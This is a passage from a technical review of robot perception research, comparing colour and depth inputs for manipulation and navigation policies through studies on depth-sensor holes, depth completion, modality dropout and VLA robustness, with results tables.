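The exponent is close to the 2 we would expect from stereo. Holes, by contrast, covered 17.5% of the wrist image at the closest range, up to 22.1% at intermediate ranges and 3.4% at the farthest.

In the simulator, the wrist camera was typically 14 cm from what it saw. At that range, the fitted model gives depth noise of 0.19 mm and holes covering 16.4% of the image. For the fixed camera, the figures are 2.86 mm and 2.1%. The wrist camera is about 15 times as precise, but holes cover about eight times as much of its image.

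Rasool and colleagues added the noise to each pixel independently. To make holes, they divided each depth map into 256 square blocks and deleted a new random selection in every frame. At the wrist camera's measured rate, this removed about 41 blocks per frame.

All the policies used ACT, one of the two designs in the OBSBench comparison, and received colour images from both cameras. The depth policies also received a depth map from each camera and a validity mask, an image that marks every pixel as measured or missing. Each policy used one of three image encoders: ResNet-18, trained from scratch; DINOv2, pretrained on ordinary images; or MoGe-2, a version of DINOv2 trained further on geometry. The main task, PickCube, was to pick up a cube. Only the ResNet-18 policies also attempted StackCube, which was to put one cube on another. Each combination had eight training runs with different random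 seeds, and each run had 200 test episodes.

The study defines two measures, both in percentage points and averaged over the eight seeds:

benefit = success with depth − success of an RGB-only policy with the same encoder

reliance = success with depth − success of the same policy with its depth blanked

Rasool and colleagues blanked the depth input by replacing every value in a frame with that frame's median and marking every pixel as valid. A policy can rely heavily on its depth input without benefiting from it, meaning that it succeeds no more often than a colour policy would.

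| | PickCube, ResNet-18 | PickCube, DINOv2 | PickCube, MoGe-2 | StackCube, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB-only success rate | 47.9% | 76.2% | 69.0% | 43.9% |
| Benefit, perfect depth | +8.2 | +8.6 | +8.8 | +17.1 |
| Benefit, noise but no holes | +9.9 | +9.9 | +10.0 | +19.3 |
| Benefit, noise and holes | −1.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +6.4 |
| Reliance, noise but no holes | 40.4 | 34.9 | 51.8 | 47.6 |
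| Reliance, noise and holes | 4.7 | 2.7 | 17.9 | 2.8 |

Depth without holes added about 10 points on PickCube, and the camera's normal noise made no measurable difference. At 20 times that noise, when the wrist readings were off by about 4.5 mm, depth still added 11.0 points for ResNet-18, 7.3 for DINOv2 and 5.6 for MoGe-2. The noise had to reach 100 times its normal level, an error of more than 2 cm, before no encoder showed a statistically significant benefit.

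Holes in the depth images at the camera's measured rate removed the benefit of depth on PickCube and most of it on StackCube. The loss compared with hole-free depth was 8 to 13 points and remained statistically significant in all four cases after correction for multiple comparisons. Putting holes only in the depth from the wrist camera, the more precise of the two, reduced performance about as much as putting them in the depth from both cameras.

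The size of the original benefit is less certain. As a control, Rasool and colleagues trained policies whose depth input was the same constant everywhere, which adds network capacity but no information. On StackCube, this raised success by 9.1 points, about half the gain from perfect depth. On PickCube, it lowered ResNet-18's success by 7.1 points, which they could not explain. They estimate that the depth information itself raises success by roughly 5 to 15 points.

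Blanking the depth map can overstate how much a policy relies on depth. Policies trained on hole-free depth did 25 to 42 points worse than RGB-only policies when their depth was blank, so much of the drop probably came from the blank map being unfamiliar. Rasool and colleagues also tested the policies with depth from a different scene. On PickCube, this swap lowered the scores of policies trained on hole-free depth by 8.1 points with ResNet-18, 29.8 with DINOv2 and 33.2 with MoGe-2. Policies trained on depth with holes lost at most 2.4 points, which suggests they had learned to work almost entirely from colour.

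By the same measure, reliance fell to half its hole-free value when holes covered only 0.9% of the wrist image for ResNet-18, 1.9% for DINOv2 and 6.1% for MoGe-2. These thresholds are rough, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 7.6% for ResNet-18.

### The role of the validity mask

A missing reading appears in two of the policy's inputs, as a zero in the depth map and as a mark in the validity mask. To find out which mattered, Rasool and colleagues filled some holes with the depth of the nearest valid pixel and trained policies with a mask that marked every pixel as valid. These are the reliance scores on PickCube with blanked depth, rounded to whole points. The scores for filled holes marked as valid are calculated from averages in the paper.

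| Holes | Mask | ResNet-18 | DINOv2 | MoGe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left empty | Marks them as missing | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| Filled | Marks them as missing | 5 | 4 | 23 |
| Left empty | Marks everything as valid | 16 | 23 | 57 |
| Filled | Marks everything as valid | 40 | 34 | 53 |
| None | Marks everything as valid | 40 | 35 | 52 |

Filling the holes in the depth images had almost no effect while the mask still marked them as missing. Marking the holes as valid without filling them made the policies use depth again, but brought no significant benefit because a sixth of the wrist image now appeared to be a surface at zero distance. Doing both restored most of the benefit, with gains of 7.1, 7.4 and 10.6 points over RGB-only policies.

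Policies given an accurate mask of the bad depth pixels largely stopped using the good pixels too, even though the mask lets the network ignore only the bad ones. Rasool and colleagues think the network discounts the whole depth channel because every frame marks the input as incomplete, but they didn't examine the network's internal features to check.

One recommendation is to fill holes in the depth image before it reaches the policy, and to leave the marks showing where the holes were out of the policy's input. This is riskier on a real robot than in the simulation, where the holes are random blocks that usually have good readings next to them. If a real hole covers a whole glass, the nearest valid pixels may belong to the table behind it. The policy would then receive depth values that show empty space where the glass stands, with no sign that they were filled in.

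### Holes that appear only in use

So far, each policy's depth input had the same kind of holes, if any, in training and testing. Developers often train on clean simulated depth and then deploy the policy with a real camera, so Rasool and colleagues also tested the policies trained without holes on depth with holes. The table shows success rates on PickCube with holes at the wrist camera's measured rate.

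| Encoder | RGB-only policy | Depth policy, no holes | Same depth policy, holes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| DINOv2 | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| MoGe-2 | 69% | 79% | 42% |

With DINOv2 and MoGe-2, policies that had gained 10 points from depth fell well below those trained without it. ResNet-18 also fell short, by 4 points, but that could be chance. Even holes covering 0.5% of the image, roughly one block in 256, lowered scores by 4 to 10 points. The encoders that had made the most use of depth from the scene lost the most. A depth sensor thus reduced failures as long as it worked as it had in training, but it made the policy vulnerable to a sensor shift that could not affect a colour policy.

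Removing holes in the depth readings at test time didn't help policies that were trained with them. In 26 such tests, success changed by at most 4.1 points. A policy seems to learn during training how much to rely on depth, and better readings at test time don't change that.

### How far these results reach

All the policies ran in simulation, shared one design and learned from a motion planner's demonstrations. The conclusions are based on two tasks. In a third, pushing an object across a table, depth didn't help even when the depth images had no holes. Rasool and colleagues expect vision-language-action models (VLAs) to ignore incomplete depth in the same way, but they didn't test any.

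The simulated holes were also easier to handle than real ones in some ways. Real holes form larger connected areas and stay on the same surfaces from frame to frame, so an object can remain invisible for a whole episode. Placing the holes according to the real camera's spatial pattern made no significant difference, but the policies in that test already made little use of depth. The simulated noise was also simplified, with independent errors that largely cancel out over neighbouring pixels, whereas a real camera can shift a whole surface in the same direction. So it is safer to conclude that small random errors are harmless at close range than that precision never matters.

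The tests differed systematically from training only in the holes added at test time. The roughly 10-point benefit therefore shows that depth helps with the task, not that it helps under new lighting or with a moved camera.

Noise matters more for a robot crossing a room because the distances are longer. The depth-only Habitat agents described earlier lost much of their SPL when their readings were noisy.

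### Depth errors in real homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) tested three systems on a wheeled robot in six homes that were new to it. In each object-goal task, the robot had at most 200 actions to stop within a metre of an object such as a bed or a television. Each system attempted 60 tasks, and the tests took about 45 hours of robot time in total. All three systems received colour and depth images from the same camera, so the study compared ways of using the sensors.

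In the modular system, a network trained on ordinary photographs labels the objects in the colour image, and the depth readings place those labels on a top-down map with 5 cm cells. A learned module predicts where on the map an object such as a couch might be, and a conventional planner finds a path there. The classical system uses the same kind of map but always heads for the nearest unexplored area. The end-to-end system is a network that turns colour, depth and object labels directly into movements.

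| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The end-to-end figures overstate the drop for any one policy because they come from different versions. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten tasks in the one real home where Gervet and colleagues tried it. For the full test, they chose a version that had scored only 48% in simulation. That version fell to 23%, still a large drop, even though it had a depth camera. Gervet and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the difference between simulated and real colour images. In the modular system, the learned exploration module takes only the map as input, and the map looks much the same in simulation and in the real world.

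The modular system's rise is less certain, because the standard error on a score of 90% over 60 tasks is about 4 points, and the real and simulated homes were different. But the causes of failure also changed. In simulation, 18.6% of attempts failed, and more than half of those failures came from misidentified objects, often because defects in the scanned homes made the objects hard to recognise. None of the system's six failures in real homes had that cause.

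Depth errors caused five of the six failures. In three, noisy depth readings blocked a route on the map. Gervet and colleagues show that this can happen when the robot approaches a door at an angle and the noise closes the opening. In the other two, reflections on a television produced depth readings beyond the sensor's range, so the screen didn't appear on the map. Depth errors also caused six of the classical system's 12 failures. A mirror caused a different error for that system, in which a reflected bed appeared on the map as a second bed where there should have been a wall.

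The simulator assumed perfect depth, so failures caused by depth errors could not occur in it. Developers who used it to decide what to fix would have worked on object recognition, although recognition errors were not what stopped the modular robot in real homes.

In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found similar trouble when they tracked a moving camera through two rooms with a lot of glass. The camera's estimated path drifted severely with raw depth, but became much smoother and more accurate after a network filled in the missing readings.

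### Training with realistic errors

One remedy is to simulate sensor errors during training, but they have to resemble the real camera's errors. When Gervet and colleagues trained their end-to-end policy with Habitat's general model of indoor depth noise, it performed worse in real homes. They suspect that the noise model didn't match their camera.

Recent systems learn the depth sensor's errors from data. *RealD²iff* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that builds an image in small steps, to make clean simulated depth resemble a real sensor's output. In tests with four policies on four tasks, this improved transfer to a real robot without further training there. *DiffuDepGrasp* (2025) also models depth noise with diffusion. It compares its method with policies trained on clean depth, policies trained on depth with generic random noise, and a version that fills the holes in the real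 depth map. Simpler methods can also help a lot. *DAWN* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which simulating eight kinds of depth error led to a gain of 56 percentage points.

The results of Rasool and colleagues suggest a limit to this approach. Holes in the depth data did not disrupt the policies trained with them, but only because those policies had mostly stopped using depth. A policy can thus become robust to a bad sensor by largely ignoring it, which loses the benefit the sensor was meant to provide. To detect this, developers would have to compare the policy with an RGB-only one or test it with depth from another scene.

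### Filling in the missing depth

Depth completion repairs the policy's depth input without changing the policy. A network takes the colour image and the raw depth map and outputs a depth map without holes. To build such networks for particular cameras, Liu and colleagues recorded the typical errors of seven depth cameras, trained networks to reproduce those errors on simulated images, and then trained the completion networks to correct them.

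The result was tested with policies that used only depth and had trained entirely on perfect simulated depth. In the kitchen task, an arm had to put a bowl in a microwave and close the door. In the canteen task, it had to move a fork, empty a plate and put the plate away. Both tasks were difficult for depth cameras because, in the raw depth, the microwave's glass door appeared as a hole and the fork didn't appear at all. The table gives the number of fully completed tasks in 30 trials. The D435 is a stereo camera and the L515 is a time-of-flight camera.

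| Camera | Repair network | Kitchen | Canteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| D435 | None | 0 | 0 |
| D435 | PriorDA (general-purpose) | 7 | 0 |
| D435 | Built for the D435 | 26 | 14 |
| D435 | Built for the L515 | 14 | 0 |
| L515 | None | 0 | 0 |
| L515 | PriorDA (general-purpose) | 2 | 3 |
| L515 | Built for the D435 | 9 | 9 |
| L515 | Built for the L515 | 18 | 22 |

With the matching network, the real robot did about as well as the simulated one or better. The policies that scored zero on raw depth had been trained on depth images without holes and had no colour input, so their scores don't show that raw depth is useless. In a separate test with demonstrations from a real robot, repairing the depth images raised success from 0% to 40% on one task and from 20% to 60% on another, with 15 trials each.

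The network built for the L515 had about 30% lower average error on D435 test images than the D435's own network. But when the robot used the D435, the L515 network did much worse and never completed the canteen task. A low average error can hide a large error on a fork, which covers few pixels but determines whether the task succeeds. The repair also limits the robot to around six corrections a second, because it took about 0.15 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card.

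Tan and colleagues hid parts of depth maps, especially around holes left by real cameras, and trained their completion network, LingBot-Depth, to predict the hidden parts. They then used it with a robot hand that plans its grasps from colour images and a point cloud. The table shows the number of successful grasps in 20 trials per object.

| Object | Raw depth | Repaired depth |
|---|---|---|
| Steel cup | 13 | 17 |
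| Transparent cup | 12 | 16 |
| Toy car | 9 | 16 |
| Transparent storage box | Could not grasp | 10 |

Results improved most for the storage box, but half the attempts still failed, partly because the network's predictions for very transparent surfaces were sometimes wrong. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-Depth 2.0, which improves the system with a better pretrained encoder and more training data. The new version leads on 14 tests of depth completion, but the experience with the D435 is a reason to want robot trials as well.

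When a depth sensor misses parts of a transparent object, completion methods can fill the gaps with wrong values that look like measurements. In *MIR-Depth* (2026), some earlier methods blurred the outlines of glass objects into the table or filled the inside of a hollow container with background depth. Grasps planned from those maps would have hit the table or missed the container's opening. MIR-Depth recovered thin rims and curved walls more accurately on the objects tested.

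Completion also makes a depth-only system depend on appearance again. The policy still receives no colour, but the network that fills the holes does, and it has to infer the shape of a glass from its appearance. Unfamiliar lighting could therefore cause this network to predict the wrong depth, leading to a failed grasp. Tan and colleagues varied colours and added blur and image noise during training to reduce this risk. Their grasping trials compared different objects but not different lighting, so they don't show how much of the risk remains.

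### Better stereo matching

Newer networks can also produce better depth from a pair of ordinary colour images, by learning to match them even where simply comparing pixels fails. *ExStereo* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds one of these networks to existing VLAs. The network computes the disparity, and the system converts this to depth using the formula given earlier, then builds a point cloud. It draws the cloud from the top, front, left and right, and the part of the VLA that chooses actions can use these views alongside its usual input.

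On ten simulated two-armed tasks, the average success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, rose from 51.2% to 76.4%. On a real robot, the number of successes in 60 trials rose from 16 to 50. Some of the gain came from an extra stage of training on a large set of stereo images. Without that stage, the simulated average was 62.8%, so the new input and its network account for about 12 of the 25 points.

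These figures compare a VLA that has stereo depth with one that has none, so they don't show whether learned stereo would beat a depth camera with its holes repaired. Learned stereo also depends on appearance, since it starts from two colour images, and it needs an accurate measurement of the distance between the lenses. *Robo3R* (2026) goes further and replaces the depth camera with a network that estimates geometry from colour images, an approach that a later section covers.

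## What is lost without colour, and does combining sensors help?

Some tasks are impossible without colour, however good the depth sensor is. A policy that receives both colour and depth can in principle do these tasks and cope with new lighting. In one set of robot-arm experiments, a policy with both inputs did far better than policies with only one of them. But a policy with two sensors can come to depend on one of them, and when that sensor's readings go wrong, it may do worse than a policy trained without that sensor.

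### Failures that only colour prevents

*GaussGym* (Escontrela, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that renders scenes realistically enough to train walking robots on colour images. In one test, the robot had to cross an obstacle field to reach a goal, and during training it was penalised for stepping on a yellow patch on the floor. A policy trained on colour images walked around the patch, while a policy that received only depth walked through it.

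Longer training would not have solved the problem, because a yellow patch flat on the floor doesn't change the depth map. A depth policy could avoid the patch only if something with a visible shape, such as a box, always stood beside it. Depth maps also don't show a pedestrian crossing painted on a road.

This was a single simulated scenario, and Escontrela and colleagues describe the path each policy took but give no success rates. The test also does not show how the colour policy would handle other colours. A robot that learned to avoid yellow floor might also avoid a harmless yellow rug, or walk over a blue patch that carries the same penalty.

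Colour also matters when a robot has to pick out one object from several, because objects such as tins may differ only in their labels. *DIPOLE* (Tang, Geng and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested DP3, the point-cloud policy from the cabinet experiment, without colour. DP3 never succeeded in three simulated tasks whose targets were alphabet soup, butter and tomato. On a real robot, it picked the butter out of a group of seven objects in 12% of trials, while a policy with colour images succeeded in 84%.

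The missing colour probably doesn't explain all of these failures. The seven objects on the real table also differed in size and shape, so colour wasn't the only way to identify the butter. DP3 did just as badly when it had no objects to tell apart. It succeeded in 1.4% of trials in a task that involved picking up a single bottle by its 2 cm cap, against 18% for the colour policy. The cube-stacking task in OBSBench is clearer evidence that colour matters, because the policy had to put a red cube on a green one and almost never managed it without colour.

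### How one input can crowd out the other

Adding a second sensor can make an agent perform worse. In Habitat, agents with colour and depth did worse than agents with depth alone, and adding a fixed camera to a hand camera made some robot-arm policies less robust. One possible reason is modality collapse, in which a policy with two inputs comes to rely on one and barely learns to use the other.

Call the inputs A and B. One encoder turns A into features z_A, another turns B into features z_B, and a fusion module h combines them into c = h(z_A, z_B), which the policy uses to choose an action. Training adjusts the weights of each encoder to reduce a loss L, which measures the policy's error. The size of the adjustment depends on the gradient, which for encoder B, with weights θ_B, is:

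∂L/∂θ_B = ∂L/∂c × ∂c/∂z_B × ∂z_B/∂θ_B

The factors on the right-hand side measure, from left to right, how much the loss depends on the combined features, how much the combined features depend on B's features, and how much B's features depend on encoder B's weights. If any factor is close to zero, encoder B almost stops learning.

Suppose A is easier to learn from. Early in training, the network reduces its error mostly through A, and the fusion module gives A more weight. The combined features then depend little on B, so ∂c/∂z_B is small. As the predictions from A improve, the error falls and ∂L/∂c shrinks too. Encoder B now receives hardly any gradient, even if B contains everything the policy needs. The trained policy works well under the training conditions but has A's weaknesses. If A is the colour image, new lighting can make the policy fail even though the point cloud hasn't changed.

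A simple policy shows this. Suppose the correct action is a number s, input A reads 3s and input B reads s, so either input alone would be enough. The policy predicts a × 3s + b × s, where the weights a and b both start at zero. Because A's readings are three times as large, training changes a three times as fast as b. Learning stops when a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, because the prediction is then correct. A now supplies 90% of the answer and B supplies 10%. If A fails and reads zero, the prediction drops to a tenth of the correct value, even though B's reading is still correct.

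Tang and colleagues rely on earlier studies of multimodal networks for evidence that gradients become this unequal. The equation shows how collapse can happen, but not how often it happens in robot policies. A policy may also neglect an input for a different reason, as when policies trained on depth maps with holes learned to rely mostly on colour.

### Modality dropout

Modality dropout hides inputs at random during training, so that the policy has to learn to act on each one. The combined features become:

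c̃ = h(m_A z_A, m_B z_B), with m_A, m_B ~ Bernoulli(1 − p)

Each m is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and the training program redraws both at every step. When m_A is 0, the fusion module receives zeros in place of A's features. The policy can then reduce its error only by making better use of B (and of proprioception, which stays available). Encoder B therefore keeps receiving a useful gradient, however easy A is to learn from.

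Tang and colleagues set p to 0.2, so both inputs are present in 64% of training steps, only A in 16%, only B in 16%, and neither in 4%.

If the simple policy above were trained with dropout at this rate, A and B would each supply about 56% of the answer. Without A, the prediction would then be 56% of the correct value instead of 10%. But with both inputs present, it would be 11% too high, because the policy has no way to adjust when nothing is missing. A neural network can learn to make that adjustment, but preparing for a missing input can still make a policy less accurate when all its inputs work.

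### DIPOLE against single inputs

To tell whether a policy that combines two sensors keeps the strengths of both, we need to compare it with policies that use each sensor alone. *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a platform that generates simulated environments for training agents, reports that navigation agents did better with RGB-D images than with text-only input. It attributes the improvement to the combination of geometric and semantic information, but a comparison with text can't separate the contribution of colour from that of depth.

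Tang and colleagues did include single-input policies. Their own policy, DIPOLE, takes a colour image and a colourless cloud of 4,096 points, both from one RGB-D camera. A ResNet encodes the image and DP3's encoder handles the cloud. After modality dropout, a cross-attention layer lets the features of each input draw on those of the other, and a residual connection also passes on the original features. The six baselines use the same action-generation method and proprioception encoder, and differ only in which visual inputs they receive and how they encode them.

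The 18 simulated tasks are really six tasks at three levels of variation. Level 0 is the original task. Level 1 varies the materials of the walls, table and objects, and also rotates the table. Level 2 varies the camera position as well. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task. It then had 200 trials, half of them with the same range of variation as in training and half with values held out of training. These are the average success rates, which appear to cover only the held-out half:

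| Policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIPOLE | 68% | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| RGB, ResNet | 46% | 17% | 19% | 27% |
| RGB-D, ResNet | 43% | 23% | 21% | 29% |
| RGB-D, ViT | 44% | 36% | 20% | 32% |
| RGB-D, MultiMAE | 48% | 32% | 20% | 33% |
| Point cloud, DP3 | 12% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Point cloud, PonderV2 | 19% | 15% | 8% | 14% |

(The scores that the paper lists for each task give slightly higher averages for ViT and MultiMAE, 37% and 36%.)

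DIPOLE lost four points between level 0 and level 2, while the RGB policy lost 27. The three RGB-D policies also received both colour and depth, but all fell to about 20% at level 2, so having both was not enough. DIPOLE combines its inputs differently from these policies, but its depth readings are also in a different format, so we can't attribute the whole gap to how it combines inputs.

Tang and colleagues report that DIPOLE outperformed the baselines by an average of 39.1 percentage points, but some of those baselines were very weak. DP3, for example, closed a box in 58% of trials but averaged about 1% on the other five tasks. DIPOLE's lead over the best baselines was still large, at about 30 points.

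Combining colour images with point clouds sometimes worked where neither input worked alone. With alphabet soup and tomato as the targets, at levels 1 and 2, the RGB policy and DP3 each succeeded in at most 1% of trials, while DIPOLE averaged 72%. A policy that had come to rely on only one input could hardly have done this. Perhaps DIPOLE used the colour image to identify the right object and the point cloud to help locate it.

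It's also possible to get such a result without dropout. The RGB-D ViT averaged 61% on the alphabet soup task over all three levels, so even if it never failed at level 0, it must have succeeded in about 40% of trials across the other two. But combining sensors didn't help with every task. At stacking cubes, DIPOLE succeeded in 3% of trials and the RGB policy in 10%.

On a real robot, DIPOLE's advantage over the colour policy was smaller:

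| Task | DIPOLE | RGB | RGB-D | DP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick butter from a group of objects | 100% | 84% | 80% | 12% |
| Fetch a bottle | 22% | 18% | 2% | 1% |
| Pour cereal | 100% | 88% | 84% | 80% |
| Insert a plug | 36% | 25% | 16% | 0% |

Most of these scores come from 25 trials, so a single trial changes a score by four percentage points. The bottle task had 143 trials, one for each position in the workspace, and only 30 of those positions had appeared in training. DIPOLE's lead on that task is about six successes.

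Tang and colleagues then tested the policies under six changes that had not occurred in training. Under a strong light that cycled through different colours, the RGB and RGB-D policies failed to fetch the bottle, but DP3 and DIPOLE succeeded. When the tablet in the plug task was in a new place, DP3 and the RGB-D policy failed, but the RGB policy and DIPOLE succeeded. DIPOLE coped with all six changes, as we would hope of a policy that keeps the strengths of both inputs, and no other policy coped with more than three. However, Tang and colleagues reported only success or failure for each change, so we don't know how reliable DIPOLE was.

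### How much of the gain comes from dropout?

Tang and colleagues conclude that without modality dropout, the combined policy performs only as well as the best single input. To test this, they removed or replaced parts of DIPOLE on the box-closing task. Each cell below gives the success rate within the training range, then the rate with held-out values.

| Policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
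| DIPOLE | 100% / 97% | 94% / 95% | 95% / 95% |
| Without dropout | 86% / 80% | 70% / 67% | 95% / 93% |
| Without residual connection | 76% / 82% | 52% / 52% | 94% / 86% |
| Features joined end to end, no cross-attention | 80% / 76% | 87% / 86% | 69% / 66% |
| Early fusion, no cross-attention | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 46% / 40% |
| RGB only | 81% / 52% | 40% / 20% | 42% / 32% |
| DP3 only | 82% / 60% | 73% / 77% | 82% / 38% |

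The claim fits level 1, where the policy without dropout did slightly worse than DP3. At level 0, the policy without dropout was close to the best single input within the training range but 20 points better with held-out values. At level 2, it beat DP3 by 13 and 55 points and did about as well as the full DIPOLE, so it must have been using both inputs, although nothing forced it to. Moving the camera at level 2 may have made each input harder to use on its own, which led the network to learn from both.

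Dropout helped by 14 to 28 points at the two lower levels. But at level 1, removing the residual connection lowered the score even more than removing dropout did, so the table doesn't show that dropout in particular caused the gains. The early-fusion version never succeeded, and it seems more likely to have failed to learn the task at all than to have collapsed. Tang and colleagues think it ignored the colour image and used only the point cloud, but then it should have scored about as well as DP3, which succeeded in 60% to 82% of trials at levels 0 and 1.

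Each score comes from about 100 trials, so differences of about five points could be due to chance, and the published settings list only one random seed. Closing a box was also the only simulated task that DP3 could do reasonably well. The ablation therefore can't show whether dropout made the difference in tasks where the robot had to identify an object.

### Damaged colour images with clean depth

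In *RobustNav*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) tested whether a depth sensor protects navigation agents from problems with the colour image. They trained the agents without modality dropout, on clean images from 60 simulated apartments, and tested them in 15 others. The point-goal agents had GPS and a compass, but the object-goal agents did not.

The tests used seven types of visual damage, at the highest severity where this was adjustable. Spatter imitates dirt or water on the lens, speckle noise makes the image grainy, and the narrower view reduces the camera's field of view from 79° to 39.5°. The table gives success rates. The RGB-D agents received clean depth data in every test.

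| Colour image | Point goal, RGB | Point goal, RGB-D | Object goal, RGB | Object goal, RGB-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 99% | 31% | 36% |
| Low light | 94% | 99% | 11% | 22% |
| Motion blur | 96% | 99% | 11% | 20% |
| Cracked lens | 82% | 96% | 7% | 24% |
| Out of focus | 76% | 99% | 5% | 19% |
| Speckle noise | 67% | 99% | 9% | 19% |
| Narrower view | 42% | 89% | 10% | 10% |
| Spatter | 34% | 99% | 7% | 21% |

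The two point-goal agents did equally well on clean images but differed by 65 points under spatter, so a test using only clean images would have shown no benefit from depth.

Depth helped much less with finding objects. Averaged over the seven types of damage, success was 8% without depth and 19% with it, which was about half of the depth agent's score with clean images. Good depth readings still show the agent where it can move, but it seems to need a clear colour image to recognise a mug. Depth added about 11 points with damaged images and 5 with clean ones, so the extra resistance to damage can't come entirely from depth making the object-goal agents better to begin with, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest is the main reason.

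The harm also depended on the task in ways that an image recognition test would not have predicted. An ImageNet classifier with the same type of encoder coped better with spatter than with speckle noise or an out-of-focus image, but spatter was by far the worst of the three for the point-goal agent using only colour input.

Training on altered images helped less reliably than adding clean depth. Random crops, shifts and colour changes during training raised the colour agent's point-goal success from 42% to 72% with a narrower view, but lowered it from 34% to 24% with spatter. Depth could not make up for broken motors. When the robot could turn in only one direction, the point-goal agents with and without depth each succeeded in 21% of attempts.

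### When the depth readings are noisy too

The near-perfect scores of the RGB-D agents depend on the depth readings being clean. The *RobustNav* supplement explains that realistic damage to depth is harder to simulate (it isn't obvious what motion blur does to a depth map, for example) and that leaving depth clean made it easier to separate the effects of the two sensors. It also includes a small test in which the same point-goal agent received noisy depth, without having trained on it:

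| Colour image | RGB agent | RGB-D agent, clean depth | RGB-D agent, noisy depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| Low light | 94% | 99% | 78% |
| Speckle noise | 67% | 99% | 75% |

With noisy depth, the RGB-D agent did 14 points worse than the agent without a depth sensor when the colour image was clean, and 16 points worse in low light. It did better only under speckle noise. The depth sensor removed failures caused by poor colour images but added failures caused by noisy depth.

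The RGB agent succeeded in 99% of attempts with only the colour image, GPS and compass, so the image contained enough information for the task. The RGB-D agent received the same image but could not use it to make up for the noisy depth. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that RGB-D agents rely much less on colour than RGB agents do, which would explain both the RGB-D agents' resistance to spatter and their trouble with noisy depth. We would also expect this from modality collapse, although the experiment didn't measure how the agent used each input.

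The supplement also reports a similar pattern for Occupancy Anticipation, a more elaborate agent that builds a map and won the 2020 Habitat Challenge. With noise-free sensors, its RGB-D version succeeded in 93% of attempts with clean images and 95% with spatter. A version for the challenge's noisy conditions succeeded in 66% of attempts with the standard image noise and 42% with spatter. Good depth data therefore made the quality of the colour image almost irrelevant, but the image mattered again under noisier conditions.

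### When a sensor drops out

A sensor can also stop working altogether. *Modality-invariant Visual Odometry for Embodied Vision* (Memmel, Bachmann and Zamir, 2023) tested this in visual odometry, where a robot without GPS estimates how far it has moved by comparing successive images. Small errors add up along the route until the robot loses track of the goal.

Many earlier odometry models used convolutional networks, which need the same set of image channels each time. One such model succeeded in 64.5% of navigation attempts with both colour and depth, and in none when either was missing. Memmel and colleagues used a transformer, which can work with fewer image patches when an input is missing. They also trained a version with a form of modality dropout, giving it only colour in some training batches, only depth in others and both in the rest. The paper gives the proportions as equal thirds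 in one place and as 20%, 30% and 50% in another. The tests used point-goal navigation in simulated buildings, with noise in the images and the robot's movements.

| Odometry model | All its inputs available | Colour missing | Depth missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB-D, ordinary training | 88.2% | 75.9% | 26.1% |
| RGB-D, inputs dropped in training | 92.6% | 91.0% | 60.9% |
| Depth only | 93.3% | – | – |
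| RGB only | 59.3% | – | – |

The ordinary RGB-D model relied heavily on depth. Without depth, its success rate was less than half that of a model trained on colour alone, so it had not learned to make full use of its colour images. Dropping inputs during training largely fixed this. The resulting model did about as well as a colour-only model when depth was missing, and almost as well as a depth-only model when colour was missing.

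But it still dropped 32 points when depth was removed. Dropout can train a network to use all the information in an input, but it can't add information the input lacks. The depth-only model also did slightly better than either RGB-D model with both inputs, so colour was useful here as a backup but didn't improve accuracy.

Dropout also helped when depth was missing at random from half of the readings. The model trained with dropout succeeded in 75.1% of attempts, compared with 47.2% for the ordinary one. Selecting inputs separately for each example in a batch reduced success with both inputs from 92.6% to 72.1%, although Memmel and colleagues had expected it to make training more stable. That model did better with colour missing (80.7%) than with both inputs, so preparing it for missing inputs had made it worse at combining them.

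Memmel and colleagues removed depth only from the odometry model, while the policy that chose the robot's movements still received it, so these results don't show what happens when a robot loses its depth camera completely. They also assumed that the robot can detect when a sensor has failed. A noisy depth camera like the one in the *RobustNav* test keeps sending readings that look normal, and a model trained only to cope with missing inputs has no indication that it should ignore them.

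## Can colour-only models become as robust without a depth sensor?

Pretrained 3D vision models can estimate geometry from colour images, so a robot may not need a depth sensor for this. In one close comparison on simulated tasks, a VLA that used such a model with colour images alone did almost as well in an unfamiliar environment as versions with true depth. Similar methods make policies more robust to moved cameras, which now hurt most VLAs' performance more than moderate changes in lighting do. Much less evidence exists on how well these methods work in bad light, which may make their estimates wrong.

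### Where current VLAs fail

Most VLAs receive colour images but no depth. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes these models fail by changing the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, one at a time. They moved or zoomed the camera that films the scene, changed the arm's starting pose, rewrote the instruction, varied the lighting, changed the textures of the table and background, added noise or blur to the images, and rearranged the objects. The table shows success rates for five of the ten models they tested, but the averages include all ten.

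| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | π0-fast | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 90.6% |
| Scene camera | 1.1% | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 28.5% |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 30.5% |
| Image noise or blur | 19.3% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 50.8% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 60.9% |
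| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 61.0% |
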